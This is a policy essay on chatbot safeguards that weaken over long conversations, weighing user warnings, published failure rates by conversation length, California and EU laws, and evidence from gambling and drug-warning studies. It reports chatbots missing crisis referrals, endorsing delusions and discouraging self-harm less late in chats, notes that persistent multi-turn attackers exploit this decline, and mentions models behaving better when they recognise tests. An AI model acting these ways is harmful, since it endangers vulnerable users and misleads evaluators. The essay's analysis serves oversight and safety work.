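A company can change a default much faster than it can change a model. It could turn memory off unless the user asks for it. OpenAI already lets parents turn memory off for a linked teenager's account. Adults who like continuity could turn it back on with one extra step. The company could also offer a new thread once a conversation reaches the length at which its own tests show more failures.

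Stricter settings could start partway through a conversation. OpenAI plans something similar for violence. When a user's recent chats show warning signs, ChatGPT will be more cautious with information that someone could misuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). A developer could do the same for long, emotional conversations without changing the settings for coding or writing. For instance, the chatbot could stop playing a sentient companion once the conversation reaches a certain length.

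Strict settings can apply to minors from the first message. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of features and protections that it turns on for accounts it believes belong to 13- to 17-year-olds. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, researchers at Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to make more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the researchers considered warranted. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teenage settings, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

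Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating with ChatGPT on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and the parents received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. The researchers inferred that the software relies on accumulated history, which would leave teenagers unprotected if they confide in ChatGPT on the first day. OpenAI disputes the findings, saying the tests did not reflect how its safeguards for teenagers work, according to Bot Mutiny's *Common Sense Rates ChatGPT for Teens an Unacceptable Risk* (2026).

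### What users are owed before the repair arrives

The main objection to relying on repair is that it takes time. OpenAI's October update came more than five weeks after its admission, and its safety summaries came more than eight months after. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which The Decoder calculated to be about 1.2 million people a week. Even if few of them were in long conversations, five weeks is a long time to leave them uninformed.

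No safer model existed during those weeks, though a warning may be a poor substitute for one. The developer should at least take the steps it can within days, such as suggesting fresh threads or turning memory off, and tell users why. An imperfect warning is also easier to defend if it will last only a few weeks.

The developer should remove the warning only when new tests, at the conversation lengths where the old model failed, show that the repair has worked. It should restore the warning if a later model does worse, as GPT-5.1 Instant did on OpenAI's own tests. It should also tell users when it withdraws a temporary safeguard. Free users who relied on ChatGPT in December 2025 had reason to want to know that it would no longer switch them to another model when they showed signs of distress.

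People who stay on older models need other protections. Many GPT-4o users wanted to keep it because they found GPT-5 cold, so improvements to GPT-5 would not have helped them unless the router sent their conversations to it. The router worked inside ChatGPT, so a business that runs an older model in its own product has to build its own protection. *DelusionEval* showed that moving to the newest model isn't automatically safer, so the business needs comparable results by conversation length for both models.

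Neither repairs nor recalls will reach people who have already downloaded an open-weight model, unless they choose to replace their copy. The developer can do little more for them than publish a clear warning.

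## The case for publishing test results

A business deciding whether to replace an old model needs to know how often each candidate fails, early and late in a conversation. Supporters of publication want developers to release those figures for every model. A table would give, for each kind of harm, the share of replies that fail at, say, messages 10, 100 and 400. State attorneys general asked companies in December 2025 to publish safety tests.

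Publishing failure rates helps users mainly through other people, because most users could do little with the figures and someone in distress won't look them up. A regulator can use them to check whether a repair worked, a researcher can compare them with independent results, and a group like Common Sense Media can use them to advise parents. A developer that has to publish a figure also has a reason to measure it before launch, when it can still fix the problem.

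In the failure-to-warn lawsuits, dated results would also help courts establish what a company knew. Company lawyers may see that as a reason to test less, so the proposal works only if companies are also required to test.

### What a deployer cannot find out alone

A small company that licenses a model to build a companion app has no long conversations of its own to study before launch. It could simulate some, but it would have to write believable scenarios, find people qualified to grade the replies, and repeat the tests for each model it was considering. The developer of a popular chatbot can run the tests once for all its customers and compare the results with real conversations.

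A business building on a model would not learn enough by trying the developer's own app, because the same model can behave differently there. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that they handled some discussions of suicide and self-harm worse than its earlier models did. It largely dealt with this by updating the system prompt on Claude.ai, the instructions the model reads before the user's first message. A business that uses Fable 5 through the API writes its own system prompt, so it gets the weaker behaviour unless it adds similar instructions.

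Anthropic also found that Claude Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on Claude.ai than through the API with no system prompt, in both single messages and longer exchanges. A deployer therefore needs results for the model without a system prompt as well as for the developer's app. Ideally, it would also get the test conversations so it could rerun them with its own system prompt.

How a company used the results would depend on the product it built with the model. The developer of a homework helper whose conversations end by message 30 could ignore a decline that starts at message 200. The developer of a companion app with longer conversations would need to respond, perhaps by suggesting that users start a new thread at message 150 or by choosing another model.

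### What developers publish now

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from 6 August, comes closer than most to testing this failure. It covers Sol and Luna, the two models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT, and includes two tests on self-harm. One uses fixed conversations modelled on difficult cases from real use. In the other, a simulated user reacts to what the chatbot writes, and OpenAI grades every reply in what it calls "extended conversations". The table gives the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's safety policies.

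| Model | Fixed conversations | Simulated extended conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, original version | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

In the fixed conversations, Sol did about as well as the version it replaced. In the simulated conversations, its failure rate tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. A developer that ran only the first test would have missed the increase. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no matching rise in bad replies when it tried the model in live use, and promised to investigate the difference after launch.

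OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing a result that makes its new model look worse. But readers can't tell from the result whether safeguards weaken within a conversation, because OpenAI pooled all the replies and did not give the number of turns. If the 9.9% of replies that failed were spread evenly, the last reply would be as safe as the first. If they all came in the second half of each conversation, the failure rate would be zero in the first half and 19.8% in the second. Either way, 90.1% of replies would pass overall. OpenAI must have the individual grades to calculate that figure, so splitting them by position in the conversation should take little extra work.

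OpenAI has continued this kind of test. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a section on simulated mental health conversations, as do *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (October 2026). OpenAI also tested Astra on conversations that reveal the user's intent only when read as a whole, which is similar to the scattered signs of distress in the Oxford study.

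OpenAI's tests of users who try to break the safeguards are harder to apply to long conversations. OpenAI lets a simulated attacker adapt over several turns, then counts the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. This measures how well the model withstands repeated attacks, not how well it withstands one long conversation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra resists such attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol "including across longer trajectories", but it gives no figure for the improvement and doesn't specify how long the trajectories were.

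Anthropic's system cards report multi-turn tests of harmful requests, along with tests on suicide, self-harm and disordered eating. In the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports the reverse of OpenAI's surprising result. The model gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Anthropic compared two models, but a deployer also needs a comparison of the same model at the start and end of a conversation.

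Google has published less that a deployer could use. In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, it gave its automated content-safety results as percentage changes from Gemini 2.5 Pro. A reader cannot calculate a failure rate from those changes, whatever the length of the conversation.

Independent testers have begun to check such results. In August 2026 Transluce, a research lab, published the largest outside test so far of how chatbots respond to people in a mental health crisis. It simulated over 50,000 conversations with 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with creative writing and roleplay about suicide. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also gave Transluce special access to compare their apps with their APIs, which few outsiders could otherwise do. However, the conversations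 contained just over a million messages, an average of roughly 20 each. Some may have been much longer, but the average is well below the hundreds of messages at which *DelusionEval* found that GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often.

A developer could run the *DelusionEval* test on every model before release.

### Would any law require it?

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, resembles what supporters want. It requires large developers to publish a report with each new frontier model (one trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing power) and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Because suicides and delusions happen one person at a time, a developer can leave them out however many there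 are. The law might cover a model whose refusals to help build biological weapons weakened over a conversation.

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A safeguard that weakens after 200 messages is surely a limitation. But the Act's list of the minimum information developers must provide covers the maximum size of a model's inputs, such as the length of its context window, and omits how well safeguards work within it, so a business might learn that a model can read a million tokens without learning how safely it replies after 50,000.

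The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with these duties, helps a little. Developers that sign its transparency chapter, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agree to answer deployers' reasonable requests for further information about limitations, normally within 14 days. A deployer could use this to ask for failure rates by conversation length. But the deployer would have to know about the problem, and a developer that had never run the test would have no results to share.

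The code's safety chapter, which applies to the most capable models, is a worse fit. Under it, developers report to the European AI Office mainly on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and manipulation aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers. A chatbot that confirms one man's belief about a mathematical formula fits none of these categories.

#### California's companion chatbot laws

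SB 243 will produce public data from July 2027, but not test results. Companion chatbot operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will post the data online, according to the California Legislature. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims says the reports will contain the number of times the operator referred someone to a crisis service and descriptions of its protocols for suicidal users.

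A count of referrals is almost impossible to interpret alone. An operator could report 10,000 referrals because its chatbot refers nearly every user in crisis, or because it has many more such users and misses half of them. If its safeguards weakened late in conversations, the count would fall, and readers might mistakenly conclude that fewer users were in crisis. The state would learn much more if it also asked how many messages warranted a referral and how far into the conversation each one came.

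SB 1119, California's second statute on companion chatbots, became law on 10 September 2026, and most of its duties start in July 2027. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, expect it to reach some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot to children, an operator will have to assess the risks to them and summarise its test results. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), does not require tests at different conversation lengths. A draft analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary in *SB 1119* (2026) would have covered "known vulnerabilities", but the phrase referred to children's vulnerabilities rather than the chatbot's, and legislators later removed it.

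One clause of the law addresses weakening safeguards. The law requires a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations to be off for children unless a parent changes the setting. For 16- and 17-year-olds, an operator may turn memory on by default only if it has effective protection against the "degradation of the operator's child safety measures". The clause gives "limits on multiturn conversations" as one possible protection. An operator that wanted to use this exception would have a reason to test its safeguards, because it would need some evidence that they held up.

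The public would see very little of that evidence. Operators must publish a general description of how they protect children, but they can keep the risk assessment private. Large operators also need an independent audit by 2029 and every two years afterwards, but they will publish only a high-level summary. The attorney general can obtain the full report "for cause" but must keep it confidential. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, but successive drafts collected by CalMatters (2026) show that legislators dropped this requirement.

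SB 1119 also makes the operator, meaning whoever offers the chatbot to users, responsible for the assessment. A small app company would have to assess a model it did not train, and this law does not require the developer to share any test results with the company. Published test results broken down by conversation length would greatly improve that assessment, especially since operators must already cite the public benchmarks and research they consulted.

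From January 2027, the law also repeals California's three-hourly reminder for known minors. From July, operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day.

#### A model bill with monthly figures

In January 2026 three American advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, offered state legislatures a broader alternative. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) would require every chatbot provider to assess its product for risks of harm, and publish information about it, every month. The bill protects adults as well as children. It defines a provider to include anyone who creates or distributes a chatbot, so a developer could not leave all the assessment and publication to its customers.

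Winters and colleagues do not mention conversation length. They leave the choice of metrics to the attorney general, who could require failure rates at fixed lengths without returning to the legislature. The attorney general could also choose an uninformative metric, such as a count of referrals. Their bill has no force until a state adopts it, but it would be easier to adapt to safeguards that fail in long conversations than existing laws would be.

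### Misuse, flattering tests and stale figures

Developers could fairly object that attackers could also use a table of weaknesses to learn how long to keep pressing. This is a good reason for care with results on a few subjects, such as weapons, although Salmani and Lewis's results suggest that a persistent attacker would find the weakness in minutes anyway. The objection does little to justify keeping the other results secret, because an attacker has little to gain from knowing how often a chatbot endorses delusions or stops mentioning crisis lines.

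For weapons and similar dangers, a developer could give the full results to a regulator immediately and publish them after fixing the fault. It could also publish the rates while keeping the prompts secret. SB 1119's confidential channel to the attorney general would suit the most dangerous findings, but California uses it for the whole audit report.

A developer that chooses its own test can make its safeguards look stronger than they are. It could stop at ten turns, count only active help with harm, or report an average that hides a late decline. Even an honest developer can end up with a flattering comparison. OpenAI's hard tests draw on its existing models' failures, so a new model can look better simply because it fails in different places. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with its fixed tests of attacks on Astra's safeguards, where it expected older models to score lower because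 it had designed the prompts to defeat those models.

The best response is a common protocol in which every developer would use the same passages and lengths, count turns the same way, and report the failure rate per reply at each length. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) offers a possible starting point, an open set of realistic conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. Testers could measure failure in long conversations by adding long histories before the same conversations, as Moore and colleagues did.

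A public test, however, becomes less useful as developers learn what is in it. OpenAI stopped relying on its earlier standard safety tests because newer models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. An outside body would need to keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual, which OpenAI admits limits its alignment results for Astra. Replays of real conversations might be harder to recognise as tests than conversations with a simulated user, but they raise privacy problems.

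Figures also go out of date. The Princeton audit found that GPT-5's behaviour had largely reversed within two months, although the model's name had not changed. In OpenAI's August table, the failure rate in simulated self-harm conversations fell from 16.1% for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 3.3% for its June update. Anyone still using the first figure in July would have overestimated the model's failure rate on this test about fivefold.

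That table also shows how to deal with the problem, because OpenAI listed each version by date and compared them all on the same test, so readers don't have to compare scores from separate cards. Many developers let businesses that use the API keep their product on a dated version of a model, so a business could rely on that version's figures until it moved to another. People who use the app cannot choose a version, and an update may reach them overnight. For them, the developer would have to rerun the long-conversation tests before each update that could affect safety, and publish the result even when it was worse.

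## The case against a duty to warn, and whether warnings work

Opponents of a new duty to warn can accept that safeguards weaken and still argue that a notice would mostly reach people who don't need it, that few of the others would act on it, and that it would protect the company better than it would protect users.

Most long conversations are probably harmless. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by JCOTS, the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots but only 14% used them for companionship or emotional support. Those figures count people rather than conversations, but they suggest that a notice triggered by length alone would interrupt many people using chatbots for other purposes, who would soon learn to close it without reading it.

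Sceptics also think a new law would add little. A company that conceals a known danger can already face claims for negligence or for misleading consumers. But a negligence claim usually comes after someone has been hurt, and no court has yet told developers what they must say about long conversations. A specific rule would at least set out those requirements in advance. Whether it would protect anyone depends on how people respond to warnings.

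### Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) made a well-known general case against disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*. They searched the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois and found several hundred that require one party, such as a mortgage lender, surgeon or dog breeder, to give another standard information. After reviewing studies of such laws, they concluded that mandated disclosure regularly fails because too many people have to do their part well. Legislators must choose the right information, companies must present it clearly, and readers must notice, understand and use it.

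They also argue that disclosure does harm. People can absorb only so much, so each new notice takes attention from the others, and legislators keep adding more. According to JCOTS, Virginia's two recent chatbot bills would each have required a permanent statement that the chatbot is not human, plus pop-ups every 30 minutes, when prompted, and whenever the chatbot gave regulated advice. A warning about long conversations would compete with all of these for users' attention.

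A notice can also protect the company in court. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite the case of a mobile-phone customer who argued that a contract term was too unfair to enforce. The court rejected the claim because the customer had had unlimited time to read the term. OpenAI already cites its terms of use against Adam Raine's parents, and a warning on every screen would give it a better defence. Legislators may also consider the problem solved once they have required a notice, and give up on harder reforms, which for chatbots would mean repairing the model.

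Their most troubling point here is about fairness. Disclosure helps educated, well-resourced people most, because they can best use the information. A warning about long conversations might therefore mostly help sceptical users who were in little danger anyway.

Ben-Shahar (2014) put the conclusion more bluntly in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, writing that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good". The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replied that he and Schneider overreach, ignoring many situations in which disclosure seems to work. In one example from their own paper, Los Angeles County puts hygiene grades in restaurant windows, which seems to have changed where people eat and led restaurants to become cleaner.

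A chatbot warning could be as short as a restaurant hygiene grade, but diners see the grade before they sit down and can compare it with the grade of the restaurant next door. A warning that a chatbot is "less reliable in long conversations" doesn't help users compare chatbots, and it may appear after they have spent weeks growing attached to one. Restaurants' response to hygiene grades is also better evidence for publishing comparable test results, which put pressure on companies, than for warning users individually.

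### Noticing a warning and believing it

A warning helps a user only if they notice it, believe it and act differently. Studies often measure only one of these steps.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, published in August 2026, comes closest to testing the kind of warning at issue. In the study, a chatbot tried to persuade people about public policy in a single chat. Beforehand, one group of about 500 saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, and another of similar size saw a notice saying that it intended to persuade them. Afterwards, 97.8% of the first group remembered the label, but only 79.1% of the second remembered the notice.

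People learned almost nothing from the AI label, since 98% of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to a chatbot. They did learn something from the notice about persuasion, and it made the chatbot less persuasive. This is encouraging for a warning that safeguards weaken, from which users would also learn something they can't easily see for themselves. But changing how people respond to a policy argument is much easier than getting them to leave a chatbot they depend on. Most of the timed-reminder laws require the uninformative kind of notice, like the AI label.

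*Safety Nudges*, a field study from September 2026, tested warnings in ordinary use. Paid American volunteers installed a browser extension that displayed notices about risks while they used ChatGPT or Claude. The researchers caution that differences between weeks may reflect changes in what participants were doing, or their growing awareness that the study was about chatbot risks. Their measure of trust was also hard to interpret, because the notices themselves might have made participants more confident. Users of a commercial chatbot could similarly take the absence of a warning as a sign that a reply is safe.

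### What people do after a pop-up

Online gambling offers the best evidence on whether people act on warnings. Gamblers, like heavy chatbot users, can lose track of time alone at a screen, and the company earns more if they continue.

*The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) pooled 18 studies. Pop-ups improved behaviour, such as the number of bets or the amount spent, by 0.505 standard deviations, with a plausible range of 0.256 to 0.746. They improved mental measures, such as recall and dissociation, by 0.413 standard deviations. These effects are moderate by the usual conventions, but they are short-term and varied widely between studies. Some of the studies also tested whether gamblers kept to a spending limit they had set themselves, which is easier than deciding to stop because of an unexpected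 message.

The results look much weaker on a real gambling site. *Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour. The original version gave the number of games and asked whether the player wanted to continue. Players stopped immediately in 75 of 11,232 sessions, or 0.67%. A fuller version added that few people play so long, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps. With this version, players stopped immediately in 169 of 11,878 sessions, or about 1.4%.

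The better message doubled the share of sessions that ended, but more than 98% still continued. Auer and Griffiths compared sessions before and after the change rather than assigning players at random, so something else may have contributed to the increase. Their measure also doesn't count players who read the message and stopped half an hour later, or played less the next day.

Suppose 10,000 long chatbot conversations trigger a notice, 100 of them involve someone in danger, and everyone responds as these gamblers did to the fuller message. Nearly 140 people who were not in danger would stop chatting, along with one or two who were. A company with hundreds of millions of users could still help many people this way, at almost no cost per notice, but notices can't be relied on to protect users because almost everyone in danger would keep chatting.

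Other gambling research is even less favourable. *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour* reviewed nine studies of generic pop-ups and called the evidence mixed. Several found no effect, and one linked negative and self-evaluative messages to more gambling. In another, warnings seemed to work least well on players who were losing and so had most reason to stop. These players did not slow down, whereas players who saw warnings while winning made the fewest spins.

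Forcing people to wait has a clearer effect. *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2023) analysed an experiment with 23,234 customers of Norway's national gambling operator, Norsk Tipping. After an hour of continuous play, the site locked players out for 90 seconds, 5 minutes or 15 minutes, depending on their randomly assigned group. An earlier report on the experiment, *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, found that after half of the 90-second breaks, players resumed gambling within about 36 seconds of being allowed to.

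Players who had to wait 15 minutes stayed away disproportionately longer after the break ended, but they bet as much as before when they returned. Most of the effect disappeared after the experiment, and the rest was mainly among players who had received many long breaks. Even a temporary pause could help a chatbot user who needs sleep or a chance to talk to someone else, though the old context would still be there when they resumed the conversation.

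People respond better to limits they have chosen. In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 35 of 70 iPhone users an app that showed a full-screen reminder whenever they passed their own time limit. Compared with the other 35, they spent about 29 minutes less per day on the social media app they considered most problematic, but their scores for problematic social media use did not improve significantly. The trial lasted three weeks, participants knew which group they were in, and at least one author was affiliated with the company that makes the app.

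Many people who install an app to control their own phone use eventually switch off its reminders. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* reports that 252 of 472 users of one such app had disabled the reminders or set the threshold for them so high that none appeared.

#### Boxed warnings on drugs

In March 2020, America's Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a boxed warning, the strongest caution it puts on a drug's label, for the asthma drug montelukast because of possible psychiatric side effects, including suicidal thoughts. Shanmugam, Kesselheim and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the Use of Montelukast for Asthma*, tracked the insurance records of about 600,000 to 750,000 asthma patients a month. The rate at which patients started the drug fell quickly by nearly 30% and stayed lower for two years, but the share of patients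 taking it fell by only about 5% over the same period.

The pandemic began in the same month, so the cause is less certain, although the use of other non-inhaled asthma drugs kept rising. Shanmugam and colleagues suggest that existing patients and their doctors may not have known about the warning, or may have felt the benefits outweighed the risks for someone who had had no problems. Earlier boxed warnings had mixed results too. Prescriptions fell after some of them, but did not fall measurably after the warnings for the antidepressant bupropion or for the painkiller tramadol used around medical procedures.

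Chatbot users could well follow the montelukast pattern. Someone who has had three months of friendly conversations has evidence that the product is fine, while a new user has little to weigh against a warning. But a doctor reads a drug warning on the patient's behalf and has to write the prescription, whereas a chatbot user reads the warning alone and may turn first to the chatbot to ask what it means.

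### Users in crisis or in a delusion

None of these studies tested a warning on people in the middle of a suicidal crisis or a delusion. The participants were mostly gamblers, paid volunteers, young phone users who signed up for a trial, and asthma patients. The results are some evidence of how a warning might work on a tired or absorbed user, but much weaker evidence of how it might work on the users in the lawsuits.

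A suicidal user may notice and believe a warning but no longer care whether the next reply is safe. The warning might still change whom the user believes when the chatbot and a relative disagree, but no experiment has shown this.

A deluded user may not believe a warning. A gambler who overrates their chances can learn that playing longer does not improve them, but contrary evidence does not shift a delusion. Someone who thinks the chatbot has chosen them for a mission could read "safeguards may weaken in long conversations" as proof that the company wants to silence the chatbot. Such a user might still heed a warning in a moment of doubt, but the developer would have to recognise that moment.

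The sceptics are therefore right that a notice is a poor way to help people already in serious trouble. They have a weaker case against a notice that reaches users earlier or reaches the people around them. Neither the gambling studies nor the drug studies tested whether a relative who had read a warning would step in.

### When a reminder does harm

In February 2026, Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo published an opinion paper on laws that make chatbots repeat that they are not human. They argue that such reminders may not work and could worsen the distress of people who are already isolated. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* quotes Laestadius as saying it would be "a mistake to assume" that mandated reminders will greatly reduce risks for people who knowingly seek out a chatbot.

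The persuasion study supports the first half of this argument, since nearly all participants already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The second half is plausible but untested. A lonely person who gets some comfort from a companion chatbot could find it painful to be reminded every few hours that it is not human, and may have no one else to turn to. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo accept that reminders can be useful in some contexts if companies word and time them carefully. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want research on the best phrasing and on how reminders affect emotional dependence.

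A company can warn users about weakening safeguards by saying that its product makes more mistakes late in a conversation and offering a new chat. This should hurt less than telling them that their companion is unreal, though someone attached to a particular thread may still take it as advice to abandon a friend. The company could let such users keep the old thread to read, and suggest a person to contact as well as a new chat.

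The FDA's warnings about antidepressants provide the most serious evidence that warnings can backfire. From 2003, the agency warned that these drugs might be associated with suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people, hoping that doctors would monitor patients more closely. Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Intended and unintended outcomes after FDA pediatric antidepressant warnings*, found 34 studies of what followed and relied on the 11 with the best designs. The only one that measured monitoring found no evidence of an increase. Several found that young people received less mental health care, and marked rises in drug poisonings and suicide deaths followed.

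Other researchers dispute that the warnings caused those deaths. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), in *Duty to Warn*, point out that the FDA acted because placebo-controlled trials had found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among young people taking the drugs. After reviewing the research that blamed the warning for later suicides, they concluded that the warning was justified. Placebo-controlled trials are generally better at establishing cause than national trends, which many things can affect at once. However, the trials measured the risk of the drugs, while Soumerai and colleagues studied the effects of the warning, so both could be right.

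A chatbot warning is similarly dangerous only if people who stop using the chatbot lose something useful. Antidepressants are a medical treatment, whereas there is little evidence that general-purpose chatbots improve mental health. Still, some isolated people get sensible advice and crisis numbers from them, and a frightening notice could drive these people away without leading them to better help. Advising users to start a new conversation is safer than advising them to stop using the chatbot.

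Legislators may have to act before researchers settle these questions. JCOTS recommends that Virginia consider requiring a permanent notice that the chatbot is not human and break reminders every two hours for all users, though it acknowledges that these measures are untested. It argues that waiting is also risky, because it believes social media companies' voluntary commitments largely failed while evidence slowly accumulated. It also suggests reviewing the results after a year, which would be a good condition for any warning rule.

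### Free speech and one sample sentence

The First Amendment limits American governments' power to make companies speak, as well as to silence them. When a law dictates a message, courts often apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws pass. It requires the government to have a compelling reason for the message and to choose the narrowest means. For advertising and other commercial speech, courts usually require only a substantial reason and a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose.

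The Supreme Court set an easier test for some disclosures in Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court allowed Ohio to require the missing information. It reasoned that a business has little interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its own services, so the government may require such disclosures if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

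In NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), the Court limited that allowance. California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of them opposed to abortion, to tell clients that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled that the Zauderer test did not apply because the notice was about services the state provided and concerned abortion, a highly controversial subject. California also required unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed. The Court found this too burdensome because the state had shown only a hypothetical harm, and a two-word billboard might have needed a 29-word notice in as many as 13 languages. But the Court said it was not questioning "health and safety warnings long considered permissible".

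Lower courts have since blocked warnings whose science they considered unsettled. In 2024, a federal appeals court rejected Texas's health warnings for pornography sites, which linked pornography to addiction and harm to the brain. In November 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked a Colorado law that would have made social media companies show users under 18 notices about how social media affects young people's brains and health. The judge considered the subject too disputed for the easier test. But the federal appeals court that covers California let the city of Berkeley require phone shops to tell customers about federal radiation guidelines, because the notice was literally true.

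A law could require the warning "This chatbot's safety features work less reliably in long conversations." The warning describes the company's own product, so it avoids the main problem in the pregnancy-centre case. OpenAI would find it hard to call the warning controversial after publishing something very similar. The state could cite *DelusionEval* and the developer's own tests to show that the harm is more than hypothetical.

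The sentence would not be true of every chatbot, because some models intervene more strongly as a delusional conversation grows longer. A company with similar results across its safety tests could object that the state was forcing it to say something false. The law should therefore require the sentence only when tests show that the product's safeguards weaken in long conversations. A company could also argue that the easier test doesn't apply to a chat window because it is not advertising.

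A one-line warning that safeguards weaken in long conversations would probably survive a court challenge if it were tied to test results. A full-screen version after every tenth message might be too burdensome. A warning that "long conversations with chatbots damage your mental health" would be much riskier, because it makes a general medical claim of the kind that courts rejected in Texas and Colorado.

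Users may have free-speech rights of their own, since the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. That right matters more for session caps than for warnings, which leave users free to continue. JCOTS wrote in August 2026 that it was too early to say whether companies would challenge the state chatbot laws on these grounds.

### Wording, timing and repetition

A warning is most likely to work if it tells users something new and gives them an easy next step. *Designing Improved Safer Gambling Messages for Race and Sports Betting* reports that gamblers largely ignore generic slogans, and that messages can backfire when they reach the wrong people. The fuller slot-machine message did better than the plain one, but it added three things at once, so it's unclear which of them helped. In the Norwegian experiment, though, showing players how much they had recently won or lost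 seemed to have no additional effect. A chatbot company could start with the sample sentence and a button that opens a new thread.

The montelukast example suggests giving the first warning early, before the user has formed a habit. The gambling research provides little guidance on exact timing. In one study that Auer and Griffiths describe, a message after 60 minutes worked better than one after 15, 30 or 45, but in another it made no difference whether the message came after 30 minutes or 60. A second chatbot warning could appear when the conversation reaches the length at which the developer's tests show more failures, or sooner if the conversation shows signs of distress or delusion.

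Frequent warnings are harder to defend. Of the 71 players who stopped at least once when they saw the plain slot-machine message, 59 ignored it in another session. *Safety Nudges* recommends focusing on serious risks, limiting redundant warnings and letting users control how often notices appear. With complete control, someone in a delusion could silence every warning, so a developer might let users turn off routine reminders but not the rare ones triggered by signs of danger.

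Developers could test all this on their own products. Norsk Tipping needed only five weeks to compare different breaks among its customers. A chatbot company could randomly vary the wording and timing of its warning, then measure how many people open a new thread and whether the replies they then get are safer.

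## What makers of other products must disclose about known faults

Many companies already have to disclose dangerous faults in their products. Some of these faults get worse the longer the product runs, much as a chatbot's safeguards weaken during a long conversation. Part of the duty to disclose comes from product liability law, which determines who pays after an injury, and the rest comes from regulators, who can demand disclosure before anyone is hurt.

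American product liability law varies by state, but many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose volume on products appeared in 1998. The institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, so its rules aren't binding until a court adopts them.

### When a missing warning makes a product defective

*Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a CALI textbook chapter, reprints the core rule on warnings. A product is defective for lack of a warning if the risk of harm was foreseeable, a reasonable warning could have reduced or avoided the risk, and omitting it made the product "not reasonably safe". A maker can therefore be liable for a risk it never noticed but should have foreseen, which matters for a developer that has never tested long conversations.

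Under the rule, courts judge a product as of the time of sale or distribution. A toaster is sold on a single day, but a developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers delivers it again with every reply. A court could therefore treat each session as a new distribution and ask what the developer knew by then. Courts have not settled this point.

A maker need not warn about risks that are obvious or generally known, as the law firm Reed Smith (1998) explained to its clients. Most people know that chatbots make mistakes, but far fewer know that a chatbot that offered a hotline number may not do so days later in the same conversation. Some press coverage of a company's blog post is hardly enough to make this common knowledge.

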